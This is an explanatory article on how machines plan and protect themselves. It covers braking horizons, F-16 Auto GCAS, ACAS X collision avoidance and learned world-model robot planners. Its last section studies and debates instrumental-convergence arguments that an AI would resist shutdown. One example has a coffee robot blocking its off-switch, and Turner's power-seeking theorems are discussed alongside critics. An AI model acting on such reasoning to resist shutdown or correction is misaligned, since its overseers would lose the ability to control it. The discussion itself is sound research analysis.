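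The computation grows rapidly with the number of quantities. Two quantities with 100 values each give 10,000 cells, but the twelve needed to describe a drone's position, orientation and rates of movement would give 10²⁴. Wind and moving obstacles make the test stricter, because a cell counts as viable only if some action works against every disturbance the engineer allows for. With people walking about and corners the robot can't see round, there may be no state that guarantees safety. Some roboticists therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens.

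Once a machine has left the viable states, every plan it could generate ends in damage, so better planning can only help it choose the least harmful crash. A planner whose horizon is too short can take a machine out of the viable states even if all its predictions are correct. For example, a robot moving at 10 m/s that needs 10 m to stop will hit a wall 6 m ahead even if it brakes immediately. A program that looks only half a second ahead correctly predicts that the robot will be 1 m from the wall and intact, so it doesn't detect the collision.

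### Acting on an uncertain warning

So far the wall has been real. Sensors also respond to shadows and reflections, and a machine has to act before it can be sure. Suppose a warning has probability p of being a real threat, the loss from a real threat is L, and evading costs c, whether or not the threat was real. If evasion always works, ignoring the warning has an expected loss of pL and evading costs c. The machine should therefore evade when

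pL > c

With L = 1000 and c = 5, the threshold probability is 0.5%. At that probability, 199 out of 200 evasions would be unnecessary.

Evading can still be the right policy when most alarms are false. If a machine receives 10,000 warnings, each with a 1% chance of being real, evading every time leads to a total loss of 50,000, while ignoring them all leads to an average loss of 100,000. The policy with the lower loss produces about 9,900 false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how well the machine's sensors separate threats from everything else. If nearly every shadow registered as 0.01% likely to be a threat and nearly every wall as 99% likely, the same threshold of 0.5% would produce few false alarms. Most alarms will be false when most of the warnings above the threshold are only just above it.

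Waiting for another reading improves the estimate of p but reduces q, the chance that evasion will work. The machine should evade when pqL > c, so at q = 0.5 the threshold in the example doubles to 1%. At 10 m/s, the machine travels another metre for every extra tenth of a second it spends checking. ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft, makes this kind of trade-off over a series of decisions.

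Tests of protective systems often measure missed threats more thoroughly than false alarms. In their main experiments, Mandaokar and Rinner aimed every throw at the drone. They added eight flights in which balls passed at least a metre away or moved away from the drone, and it correctly did not react. False alarms could matter a great deal for a delivery drone that passes thousands of harmless objects a day, and eight flights are too few to show that they are rare.

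### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, so false alarms are a particularly difficult problem for a system meant to stop them crashing. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that 75% of deaths in F-16s come from controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the reasons include pilots losing consciousness or becoming disoriented in hard turns, and concentrating so completely on a target that they notice nothing else.

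The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come closer to the ground than a set margin, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre. Defence Blog reports that a pilot can override the system.

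The height at which this happens depends mostly on speed and the angle of the dive. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at a constant speed v follows part of a circle, and it loses a height of

h = (v²/a)(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle of the dive and a is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. At 300 m/s, with a at 40 m/s², a dive of 30° needs about 300 m of height and a dive of 60° needs about 1,125 m. Speed is squared here, as it is in the braking distance. Latency adds to the total, since in the steeper dive the aircraft loses another 260 m for every second before the pull-up begins.

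This is why the last moment to recover can come at a surprisingly high altitude. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet (790 m) above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet (1,220 m) in the other. The Air Force Safety Center said both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

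Waiting until the last moment keeps false alarms rare. Several seconds before the boundary, a diving pilot is most likely awake and about to pull up, so p is low. Taking control then could also spoil an attack or a low-level flight, and pilots who found the system a nuisance might switch it off. A pilot who still hasn't pulled up at the boundary is probably in trouble. The system can wait this long because it has a good map and a good model of how the aircraft flies, which let it predict the boundary well. An error in either could make it take control too late to prevent a crash.

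The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Its programme manager, Amy Burns, told Air Force Magazine that it saved two pilots within four months. In the first case, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep gun attack at "the very last possible second", according to the magazine. The system also saved a student pilot from an allied country who had passed out in an F-16. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the student's visit to the test squadron. The system was still in use in March 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician servicing its components.

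The totals differ slightly between sources, probably because they counted at different times:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.
- Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.
- EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to 12 F-16s. One of the F-22 pilots became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

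Whether an activation counts as a save depends on a judgement about what would have happened without it. Late activation makes that judgement easier to believe, because a pilot who regained consciousness a few seconds later would probably have been too low to pull up.

The system's failures are much less well documented than its saves. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but it doesn't report how many crashes occurred with the system working, or how often it took control unnecessarily. Without those counts, the number of saves doesn't give a success rate. Some failures follow from the design. If a pilot rolls into a steep dive too close to the ground, the aircraft may be outside the viable states before the manoeuvre can begin.

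Auto GCAS combines features of two of the cleaning robots. Like the searching robot, it uses a world model to predict an outcome, but it does not compare alternative plans. Instead, a written rule triggers a recovery that the engineers designed in advance.

### Threats nobody planned for

A machine also needs a response that fits the threat. Ashby, who built the homeostat, expressed this as the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose a machine faces D disturbances and has R responses, and that under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The machine then can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 different outcomes will occur. If only one outcome leaves the machine undamaged, some disturbances will damage it whichever responses it chooses.

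One response often deals with many threats. Braking, for example, works for a wall, a chair and a sleeping cat. The law becomes a serious limit when threats call for different responses. A robot that can only brake cannot avoid a car coming up behind it, even if it detects the car a long way off.

In the simulated pole test, one program chose from a fixed library of manoeuvres and took only 19 milliseconds per image, less than a third of the time the mapping program needed. Even with perfect distance readings, it began to crash above 5 m/s. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* attributes the crashes to the library, which contained no manoeuvre sharp enough to get past the pole.

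Designers can also narrow a machine's range of responses by filtering its sensor data. Mandaokar and Rinner's software ignores anything that moves over the ground at less than 1 m/s, so that trees and buildings don't set off a dodge as the drone flies past. They note that the filter also removes slow-moving objects such as walking people. This part of the software would therefore never trigger a dodge for a walking person, even though the drone has a manoeuvre that might avoid one.

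A machine with fixed responses has no specific response to a threat that nobody foresaw, much as the homeostat could correct only disturbances that moved a magnet. Broad responses, such as stopping or a spacecraft's safe mode, improve its odds only if it can survive while it waits. A delivery robot can usually stop and call its operator, but an aircraft can't stop in the air.

A machine that searches can assemble new responses from simple commands. A drone that chooses among four commands every tenth of a second has more than a million possible sequences for the next second. Few of these would be useful, and predicting where they lead adds to the latency. The predictions also come from the world model, so if that model contains no power lines, a route through them scores the same as a route through empty air.

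## How search over expected outcomes produces a choice

Once a machine has predicted where several actions lead, it still has to pick one of them. The usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest expected value,

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the world model's probability of o if the machine takes action a, and U(o) is the score of o under the objective.

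### The cleaning robot in numbers

Suppose the cleaning robot has four dirty rooms and just enough time to clean them all before breakfast. Recharging takes as long as cleaning one room. The objective gives one point for each room that is clean at breakfast.

If the robot docks first, it will clean three rooms. If it carries on, it cleans one room now and then three more, unless the battery dies first, which happens with probability p. Carrying on is therefore worth

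1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

At p = 0.4 this comes to 2.8 rooms, so the robot docks. At p = 0.3 it comes to 3.1, so the robot continues despite a 30% chance of losing power on the carpet. The two options are equally good at p = 1/3.

As before, survival earns no points. If only the next room counts, the robot earns 1 point for carrying on and 0 for docking, so it carries on whatever the value of p.

A different objective can reverse the choice even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose the owner has guests coming and the objective gives a point only if all four rooms are clean. Docking then scores 0 and carrying on scores 1 − p, so the robot should carry on even if the battery is 90% likely to die. Some theorists nevertheless argue that most objectives favour survival.

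### Where the scores come from

Scoring outcomes by counting clean rooms assumes that the fourth clean room is worth exactly as much as the second. An owner might value them differently. Because the rule multiplies scores by probabilities, the scores must measure how much better one outcome is than another. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such scores exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. A lottery here is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

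- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds that leave A and B some chance.

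For such a person, there is a function U such that they prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected U. Only the zero point and unit size of U are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

The proof also gives a way to find U. Four clean rooms, the owner's best outcome, get a score of 1, and one clean room, the worst, gets a score of 0. The owner then chooses between three clean rooms for certain and a gamble that yields four rooms with probability q and one room otherwise. Continuity guarantees that the owner is indifferent at some q, and that q is the score of three rooms. Independence means that replacing an outcome in a lottery with the gamble the owner values equally leaves the lottery just as good. Every lottery is therefore equivalent to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the owner prefers whichever lottery gives the larger overall chance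 of the best.

An owner who values each room equally is indifferent between docking and carrying on at q = 2/3, which corresponds to the robot's break-even point of p = 1/3. An owner who cares more about a completely clean flat might be indifferent at q = 1/2. At p = 0.4, carrying on gives a 60% chance of cleaning four rooms, so the first owner's robot should dock and the second owner's should carry on, even though both owners rank the outcomes in the same order.

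The theorem does not restrict what U can score. Someone who prefers dirty rooms can satisfy all four conditions. The theorem also does not require anyone to calculate an expected value, since it concerns only the pattern of their preferences. People often break the independence condition. For example, many choose a certain prize over a larger risky one, then switch when the chances of both shrink in the same proportion. A program that ranks lotteries by expected value, using fixed scores, always satisfies all four conditions.

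Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the robot has to estimate p. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a related theorem that derives both the scores and the probabilities from a person's preferences.

### Choosing a sequence of actions

The robot has so far compared two complete plans, but in practice it can change its plan during the night. The American mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to handle such sequences in the 1950s. He defined the value V(s) of a state s as the expected score from s onwards if the machine makes the best choice at every later step. This value satisfies

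V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next state, R is the number of points the machine earns on the way there, and γ is the discount factor. The machine only has to compare its next actions, because V(s′) already accounts for everything that follows.

Take the robot at p = 0.4 and set γ to 1, so that all rooms before breakfast count equally. Suppose the robot will pass the dock after the next room and get an exact battery reading there. If the battery will last, which has probability 0.6, the robot should continue and clean three more rooms. If it won't, the robot should dock, which leaves time for two more. Carrying on for now is worth

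1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.6

rooms, compared with 3 for docking at once. The robot now carries on at the same p that made it dock before, because it can still dock after a bad reading.

If a problem has a manageable number of states, a program can solve Bellman's equation backwards, a method called *dynamic programming*. The program finds the value of every state at the final moment, uses those values to find the values one step earlier, and continues until it reaches the start.

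### Tree search and sampling

Many problems have too many states to list, so a program examines only those it could soon reach. *Depth-limited tree search* does this in six steps:

1. The program lists the actions available in the present state.
2. For each action, the world model gives the possible next states and their probabilities.
3. The program repeats both steps from each new state until it has looked a set number of steps ahead.
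4. It scores each endpoint by adding the points earned on the way to an estimate of what the machine could still earn from there.
5. It works back towards the start. Where chance decides what happens, it averages the branches by probability. Where the machine decides, it takes the best branch.
6. The machine performs the first action of the best plan, observes the result and searches again.

The tree grows quickly with depth. With four actions and three possible results for each, it has about 250,000 endpoints at five steps and about 62 billion at ten. The estimate in the fourth step therefore has to account for everything beyond the search's depth. A cleaning robot that searches only one room ahead could still choose to dock at p = 0.4, provided its estimate is much lower for a nearly empty battery than for a full one.

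A robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so a program can't list all its possible actions and search through them. The program can sample random plans instead. In one common version, the *cross-entropy method*, each part of each movement, such as the distance to the left, has its own bell curve, and the program draws a batch of plans from these curves. It predicts where every plan leads and keeps the best few. It then shifts and narrows the curves to match them and draws another batch. After several rounds, the plans in a batch are nearly alike, and the program averages them. The arm performs the first movement of the averaged plan, and the program starts again with a new camera image. This can work with far fewer predictions than searching a full tree, but the program may settle on a mediocre plan if its first batch contained nothing close to a better one.

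### ACAS X

Aircraft collision warnings depend on the same kind of calculation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both the established system, TCAS, and its successor, ACAS X. TCAS, which uses rules, extends the two aircraft's paths in straight lines and checks whether they will pass too close. If so, it predicts the results of a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the weakest instruction in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

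ACAS X picks the instruction with the lowest expected cost, which is the expected-value rule with the signs reversed. Its engineers set up the problem as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. In the version for airliners, a state consists of five quantities:

- the difference in altitude between the aircraft
- the climb or descent rate of the pilot's own aircraft
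- the climb or descent rate of the other aircraft
- the time until the two are dangerously close horizontally
- the previous instruction to the pilot.

The actions are instructions called advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them, plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot doesn't need to act. Such systems usually issue an advisory about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

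A collision carries a very large penalty. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it, or reversing its direction each carries a small one, because needless or contradictory instructions disrupt flights and make pilots trust the system less. In the world model, the other aircraft may speed up or slow its climb at random, and pilots vary in how quickly they respond.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a program builds a table of expected costs. The program starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 5. One step before the potential collision, with both aircraft at the same altitude, issuing no advisory might lead to a collision 60% of the time, for an expected cost of 600. Advising a climb might cut the chance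 of collision to 10%, for an expected cost of 105. The program stores both figures and uses the lower one as the cost of reaching this state when it calculates the step before.

The real calculation may cover up to 10 million states. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, but the program doesn't need to trace each one because all the paths through a state share its stored cost.

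In flight, the system takes new sensor readings once a second. Because the readings are noisy, it estimates the probability of each of several states and uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average of each action's stored costs. Suppose the other aircraft is 70% likely to be slightly above and 30% likely to be slightly below. If descending has a cost of 10 in the first case and 80 in the second, its average cost is 31. If climbing has a cost of 80 in the first case and 10 in the second, its average is 59, so the system advises a descent. The program did most of the computation before takeoff, so these steps add very little latency. Whether the table has a goal is debatable, but it does store the results of a search under an objective.

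The calculation produced some advice that no engineer had written as a rule. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which pilots always take five seconds to respond. With less than five seconds left, the system stays silent even if a collision is coming, because an advisory would add a penalty without changing the outcome. When the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the system waits to find out which one will end up higher. This delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The cleaning robot also waited for more information when it carried on to its next battery reading.

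In simulated encounters, the ACAS X prototype had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. When two aircraft were safely flying 500 feet apart vertically, a common source of unnecessary alerts, TCAS issued 42,079 alerts and ACAS X issued 18,598. The risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. The researchers describe this as a 54% improvement in safety, but 0.0480 is 54% of 0.0896, so the reduction is 46%.

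These results are for an early prototype and come from models of how aircraft and pilots behave. Katz and colleagues report that the team later flew 279 scripted encounters and tested the airliner version in ordinary flights across the United States for nine months. Both stages led to changes. Regulators have since accepted ACAS X as an international standard.

### Planning through a learned world model

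Engineers wrote the ACAS X world model using what they knew about aircraft. Nobody knows how to write down everything that might happen in a kitchen, so some researchers train a neural network to predict what will happen. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta for many years, has proposed a general design for machines that plan this way, which he calls objective-driven AI.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the design into six modules, and slides by LeCun (2022) describe what each would do. A perception module estimates the present state, and a world model predicts future ones. A cost module scores states by their "discomfort", and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. A short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task, complete the design. The modules are differentiable,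 so a program can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted cost. The actor could use this to improve a plan through many small adjustments instead of drawing random ones. In a faster mode, a policy picks an action directly, much like a habit from training.

In later slides, LeCun (2024) aims for such systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The design helps here because engineers can write part of the cost module themselves and keep training from changing it. But as *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out, everything except the actor and this fixed part of the cost is a trained neural network. A penalty for breaking a glass has no effect on a plan if the world model doesn't predict that the glass will break.

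Researchers have built robots that plan with some of these parts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an arm with a two-fingered gripper. Its world model learned from about 62 hours of video of such arms and a record of how each arm moved. A separate network turns each camera image into a grid of numbers that summarises the scene, and the world model predicts how a movement will change those numbers, not the image itself.

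To give the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The program then searches for the movement that minimizes the distance between the numbers the model predicts and the numbers for that photograph. It uses the cross-entropy method, with 800 candidate movements in each of ten rounds, and looks one movement ahead. Choosing a movement takes 16 seconds on a single graphics processor. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. This took four minutes per movement with a tenth as many candidates, so picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took more than an hour.

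In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up the approach. Their largest world model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with about 300 million for the *V-JEPA 2* model. They trained it on video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with a record of the robots' actions. The system plans several movements ahead. Planning takes several seconds, and would take longer without the cluster of graphics processors that the researchers connected to the robot.

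| | V-JEPA 2 arm | RoboJEPA, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 16 seconds per movement | Several seconds per plan |
| Photographs for pick and place | Three, including two intermediate stages | One, of the final result |
| Grasp | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% |
| Lift | Not tested | 50% |
| Pick and place | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | 27% |

The pick-and-place results are hard to compare because people had divided the *V-JEPA 2* arm's task into stages. They gave it one photograph of the object in the gripper, another of the object near its destination and a third of the finished result, while the RoboJEPA arm had to work out that order itself. The *V-JEPA 2* figures also come from only ten attempts per task in each of two laboratories.

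Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It succeeded 53% of the time on pick and place, about twice their own model's rate, but only 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. They suggest that its training data contained few instructions with words like "lift". The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether search is better than a trained policy. The results do fit the idea that search can help with an unfamiliar task, because the planning program only needs a photograph of the desired result.

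Neither of these planners could protect the arm from a sudden blow. The robot finger with a reflex next to its sensor started to move 28 milliseconds after contact, while the *V-JEPA 2* program takes over 500 times as long to choose a movement. A fast protective loop would have to run alongside the program. Both world models also predict a single result for each plan, so the planners don't average over possible outcomes. If the predicted result is the same, a plan that usually works and occasionally drops the cup gets the same score as one that always works.

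### When the search works and the choice is bad

A program can do every step of a search correctly and still choose badly, most obviously when its world model is wrong. If the cleaning robot's battery has a 40% chance of dying but its model puts the chance at 30%, the robot calculates that carrying on will clean an average of 3.1 rooms. It therefore carries on instead of choosing the option that guarantees 3, even though the true average for carrying on is 2.8.

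The engineers developing ACAS X had not included approaches to parallel runways in its model. Aircraft on these approaches fly close together but are seldom in danger unless somebody makes a mistake. In simulations of them, the prototype issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. A false prediction about a pilot can have far worse results than extra advisories. In 2002, TCAS told one aircraft to climb and another to descend over Überlingen, Germany. The crew told to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft, and the two collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say a reversal would have prevented the collision.

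Searching more plans can make errors in the model more harmful. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model is as likely to overrate each one as to underrate it, independently of the others. The program picks the plan with the highest predicted score. That plan is overrated unless the model has underrated all ten, which happens about one time in a thousand. A program that compares thousands of plans is therefore likely to find some that look good only because the model is wrong about them. The program can limit the damage by checking the result after each movement and planning again, unless the first movement has already caused it.

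A short horizon can also spoil a choice. A robot that looks only half a second ahead may brake too late for a wall, and an arm that looks one movement ahead has trouble whenever it must move away from its goal before it can reach it. *V-JEPA 2* lists picking up and placing an object without intermediate photographs as a task that needs a longer horizon. But a longer horizon requires a model that stays accurate for longer, because each prediction builds on the one before and the errors accumulate. Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its target. Even after training to predict ten steps ahead, the smallest models typically left the arm stuck on the wrong side, while models with more training compute got it around the appliance.

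The search may also never generate the best action. A cleaning program that compares only "dock now" and "carry on all night" will dock at p = 0.4 and clean three rooms. It misses the plan of cleaning one room and then checking the battery, which was worth 3.6. ACAS X for airliners can't advise a turn, even where turning would be the safest response. Its engineers limited it to vertical manoeuvres because airliners can generally climb and descend better than they can turn, and because these manoeuvres keep them on their route.

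Unmanned aircraft often can't climb or descend as quickly as airliners, so ACAS Xu, a version designed for them, also gives horizontal advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five: weak and strong turns to each side, and clear of conflict. An extra option doesn't always help much; Katz and colleagues report that studies of advising aircraft to change speed found little benefit in the short time before a collision.

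An objective may omit something its designer cares about. If an ACAS X table counted only the distance between two aircraft, the system would advise pilots to climb or dive as far as possible, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that this could take them into the path of a third aircraft. ACAS X discourages such manoeuvres by also penalising advisories.

The five quantities in the actual table include the difference in altitude between the aircraft but not their height above the ground. The table therefore stores the same cost for a descent at 800 feet as at 30,000, and a search using those costs could recommend descending towards the ground to avoid another aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that some requirements were hard to include in the original calculation, so the system adds further costs in flight, including one that discourages descents at low altitude. The designers do not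 report that the omission caused an accident. They spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, repeatedly simulating encounters and adjusting the system based on the results.

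## Formal arguments on whether an objective gives a machine reason to survive

Whether the cleaning robot docked before its battery died depended on its objective and predictions. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed much more broadly that most objectives would give a capable machine reason to keep running. If they are right, people can expect such a machine to protect itself even if they don't know its objective. Their claim is part of the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that machines with very different objectives would adopt many of the same means.

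### From an objective to self-protection

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* quotes his description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His case for self-protection needs four premises:

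1. The machine takes whichever action it predicts will serve its objective best.
2. It predicts that a shutdown would set the objective back.
3. It has an action available that makes a shutdown less likely.
4. That action gains more for the objective than it costs.

Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes. With a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its overall chance of success falls to 85.5%. Blocking the switch restores the 95%, so the robot should block it. But if the robot has to take a detour to reach the switch, and spills one cup in five on that detour, blocking the switch lowers its chance of success to 76%. The fourth premise then fails, and the robot should leave the switch alone.

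Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument covers many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out in three steps. First, for a wide range of goals and situations, a machine would improve its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself. Second, machines with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation in those situations. Third, avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, so these machines are likely to avoid shutdown.

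The first step is about what would be useful, while the second is about what machines will do. Thorstad objects that a machine may have several goals, and that helping one of them doesn't necessarily help the whole set. For example, a cleaning robot might earn one point for each room it cleans and lose three for carrying on after its owner tells it to stop. If it ignored the owner to clean one more room, it would end up two points worse off. We can't infer the second step from the first without knowing what else a machine's objective contains and how much each part counts.

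Thorstad also objects to using the argument as a reason to fear an existential catastrophe. For that purpose, the argument would have to cover machines that resist shutdown even when staying on leads to the catastrophe. Many objectives would do very badly in that case. A robot that cleans flats, for example, can't do its job if there are no flats left. The objection affects how far the conclusion can be extended, but not whether it holds for the ordinary coffee robot.

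The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2025) questions the first step, the claim that survival promotes a goal. That claim depends on what it means to promote a goal, and he argues that neither of the leading accounts supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

### The view that survival must be designed in

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Animals that failed to protect themselves left fewer descendants, but no comparable selection shaped chess programs. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the article's central claim: "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled". On this view, intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and a machine would want to survive only if someone built that in.

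Boudry (2026) discusses the same theme in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, using the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. According to a summary published with the essay on the website Human Progress, the instrumental-convergence thesis treats AI too much like evolved organisms, and properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control.

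*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the online argument that LeCun's article started. The computer scientist Stuart Russell responded with the example of the coffee robot. In a transcript on Parlons Futur, he says the robot has "no built-in survival instinct", only the desire to fetch the coffee. He argues that it resists the person who could switch it off because resisting is part of the best solution to its problem, and he calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

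This partly answers the evolutionary argument, because the coffee robot doesn't need the survival instinct that animals evolved. Both sides can also agree that people choose a machine's objective and could include a penalty for resisting shutdown. They disagree about a machine whose objective doesn't mention survival or shutdown. LeCun and Zador expect it to be neutral about its survival, while Omohundro expects it to protect itself. They also disagree about how easily designers can write a better objective. In LeCun's later design for planning machines, engineers fix part of the cost module, and he would put the safeguards in that part.

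Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the exchange identified the quantity in dispute. He argues that they should have been estimating the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to do it, given an environment and some beliefs about which objective the machine might have. Turner had already started trying to calculate this probability.

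### Counting the objectives that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its results for Markov decision processes, the kind of model that ACAS X uses. There are finitely many states and actions, and the machine can observe exactly which state it is in. The objective gives each state a reward, and the machine follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected value.

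Suppose the cleaning robot can spend the rest of time in any one of four states: switched off, parked on its dock, waiting in the kitchen or waiting in the hall. Once it is off, it stays off. If the robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the reward it receives on the way to its final state makes no difference, so it should go to whichever state has the highest reward.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four conditions in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the robot should avoid shutdown. With a thousand conditions, only one of which is being off, the robot should avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the arrangements.

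In the paper's claim that *most* reward functions favour staying on, "most" is defined by swapping rewards between states. All the reward functions that can be made by swapping one function's rewards form its *orbit*. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy the reverse. The robot should settle in the shutdown state only if that state has the top reward, and swapping the rewards usually moves the top one to another state. The paper applies the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If going left means that a ghost kills the player at once, most reward functions on the game's states make it best not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the real scoring rules.

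The paper defines a machine's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the highest value the machine can obtain from s under a given reward function, and E averages over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the machine can't control it. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A machine that can choose between staying where it is and moving permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

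An action can still be optimal for most reward functions when another action leads to a state with more power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because the first is a detour for most of them.

The shutdown result also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next state counts, and if rewards are random, neither of two neighbouring states is more likely to have the higher reward. The result applies to the opposite extreme, in which only the long run counts.

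### What the count leaves out

Counting arrangements equally is a modeling choice, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good ones. A company that sells cleaning robots won't assign rewards at random. If it puts a high reward on being off whenever the owner presses the button, the robot has one of the six arrangements, and the other 18 don't affect its behavior.

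The paper also states that its theorems do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. But it suggests that machines maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. This suggestion goes some way beyond the mathematics, because real machines rarely know their exact state or have optimal policies.

Turner has since become more critical of the approach. On his site, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI safety. He also writes that the paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as a trained machine's goal. A trained policy may be only a habit, like the cleaning robot's docking, with no aim of collecting rewards. Turner has added disclaimers about this to the paper, although he still likes its theorems.

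*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops several of the assumptions. Because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, it replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which means that changing some setting of the decision-making process, such as its objective, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose that every setting under which a robot ends up off has three variants under which it ends up on, and that no two of those settings share a variant. Then at least three quarters of all the settings keep the robot on, however poorly it chooses its actions. The result covers machines that choose at random with a bias towards better options, machines that accept any option that is good enough, and even machines that minimise expected value. It still counts settings without establishing which ones developers will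 use.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2025) asks what to expect from an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options for later, but none towards survival. According to the passage quoted in *The Veto Variable*, we should not give "better than even odds" to the agent choosing what promotes its own survival.

The robot example suggests how Gallow's conclusion and the 18 out of 24 could both hold, though they seem to conflict. If staying on leads to one predictable course of events and switching off leads to another, and both have random scores, each is better half the time. Staying on has an advantage only because it lets the robot pick the best of several futures. With three to pick from, the odds are three to one in favour of staying on. If the owner planned to switch the robot off tonight and restart it tomorrow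 in a building with more rooms, the same reasoning would favour switching off. The counting arguments support keeping options open, and they support survival only where it does that.

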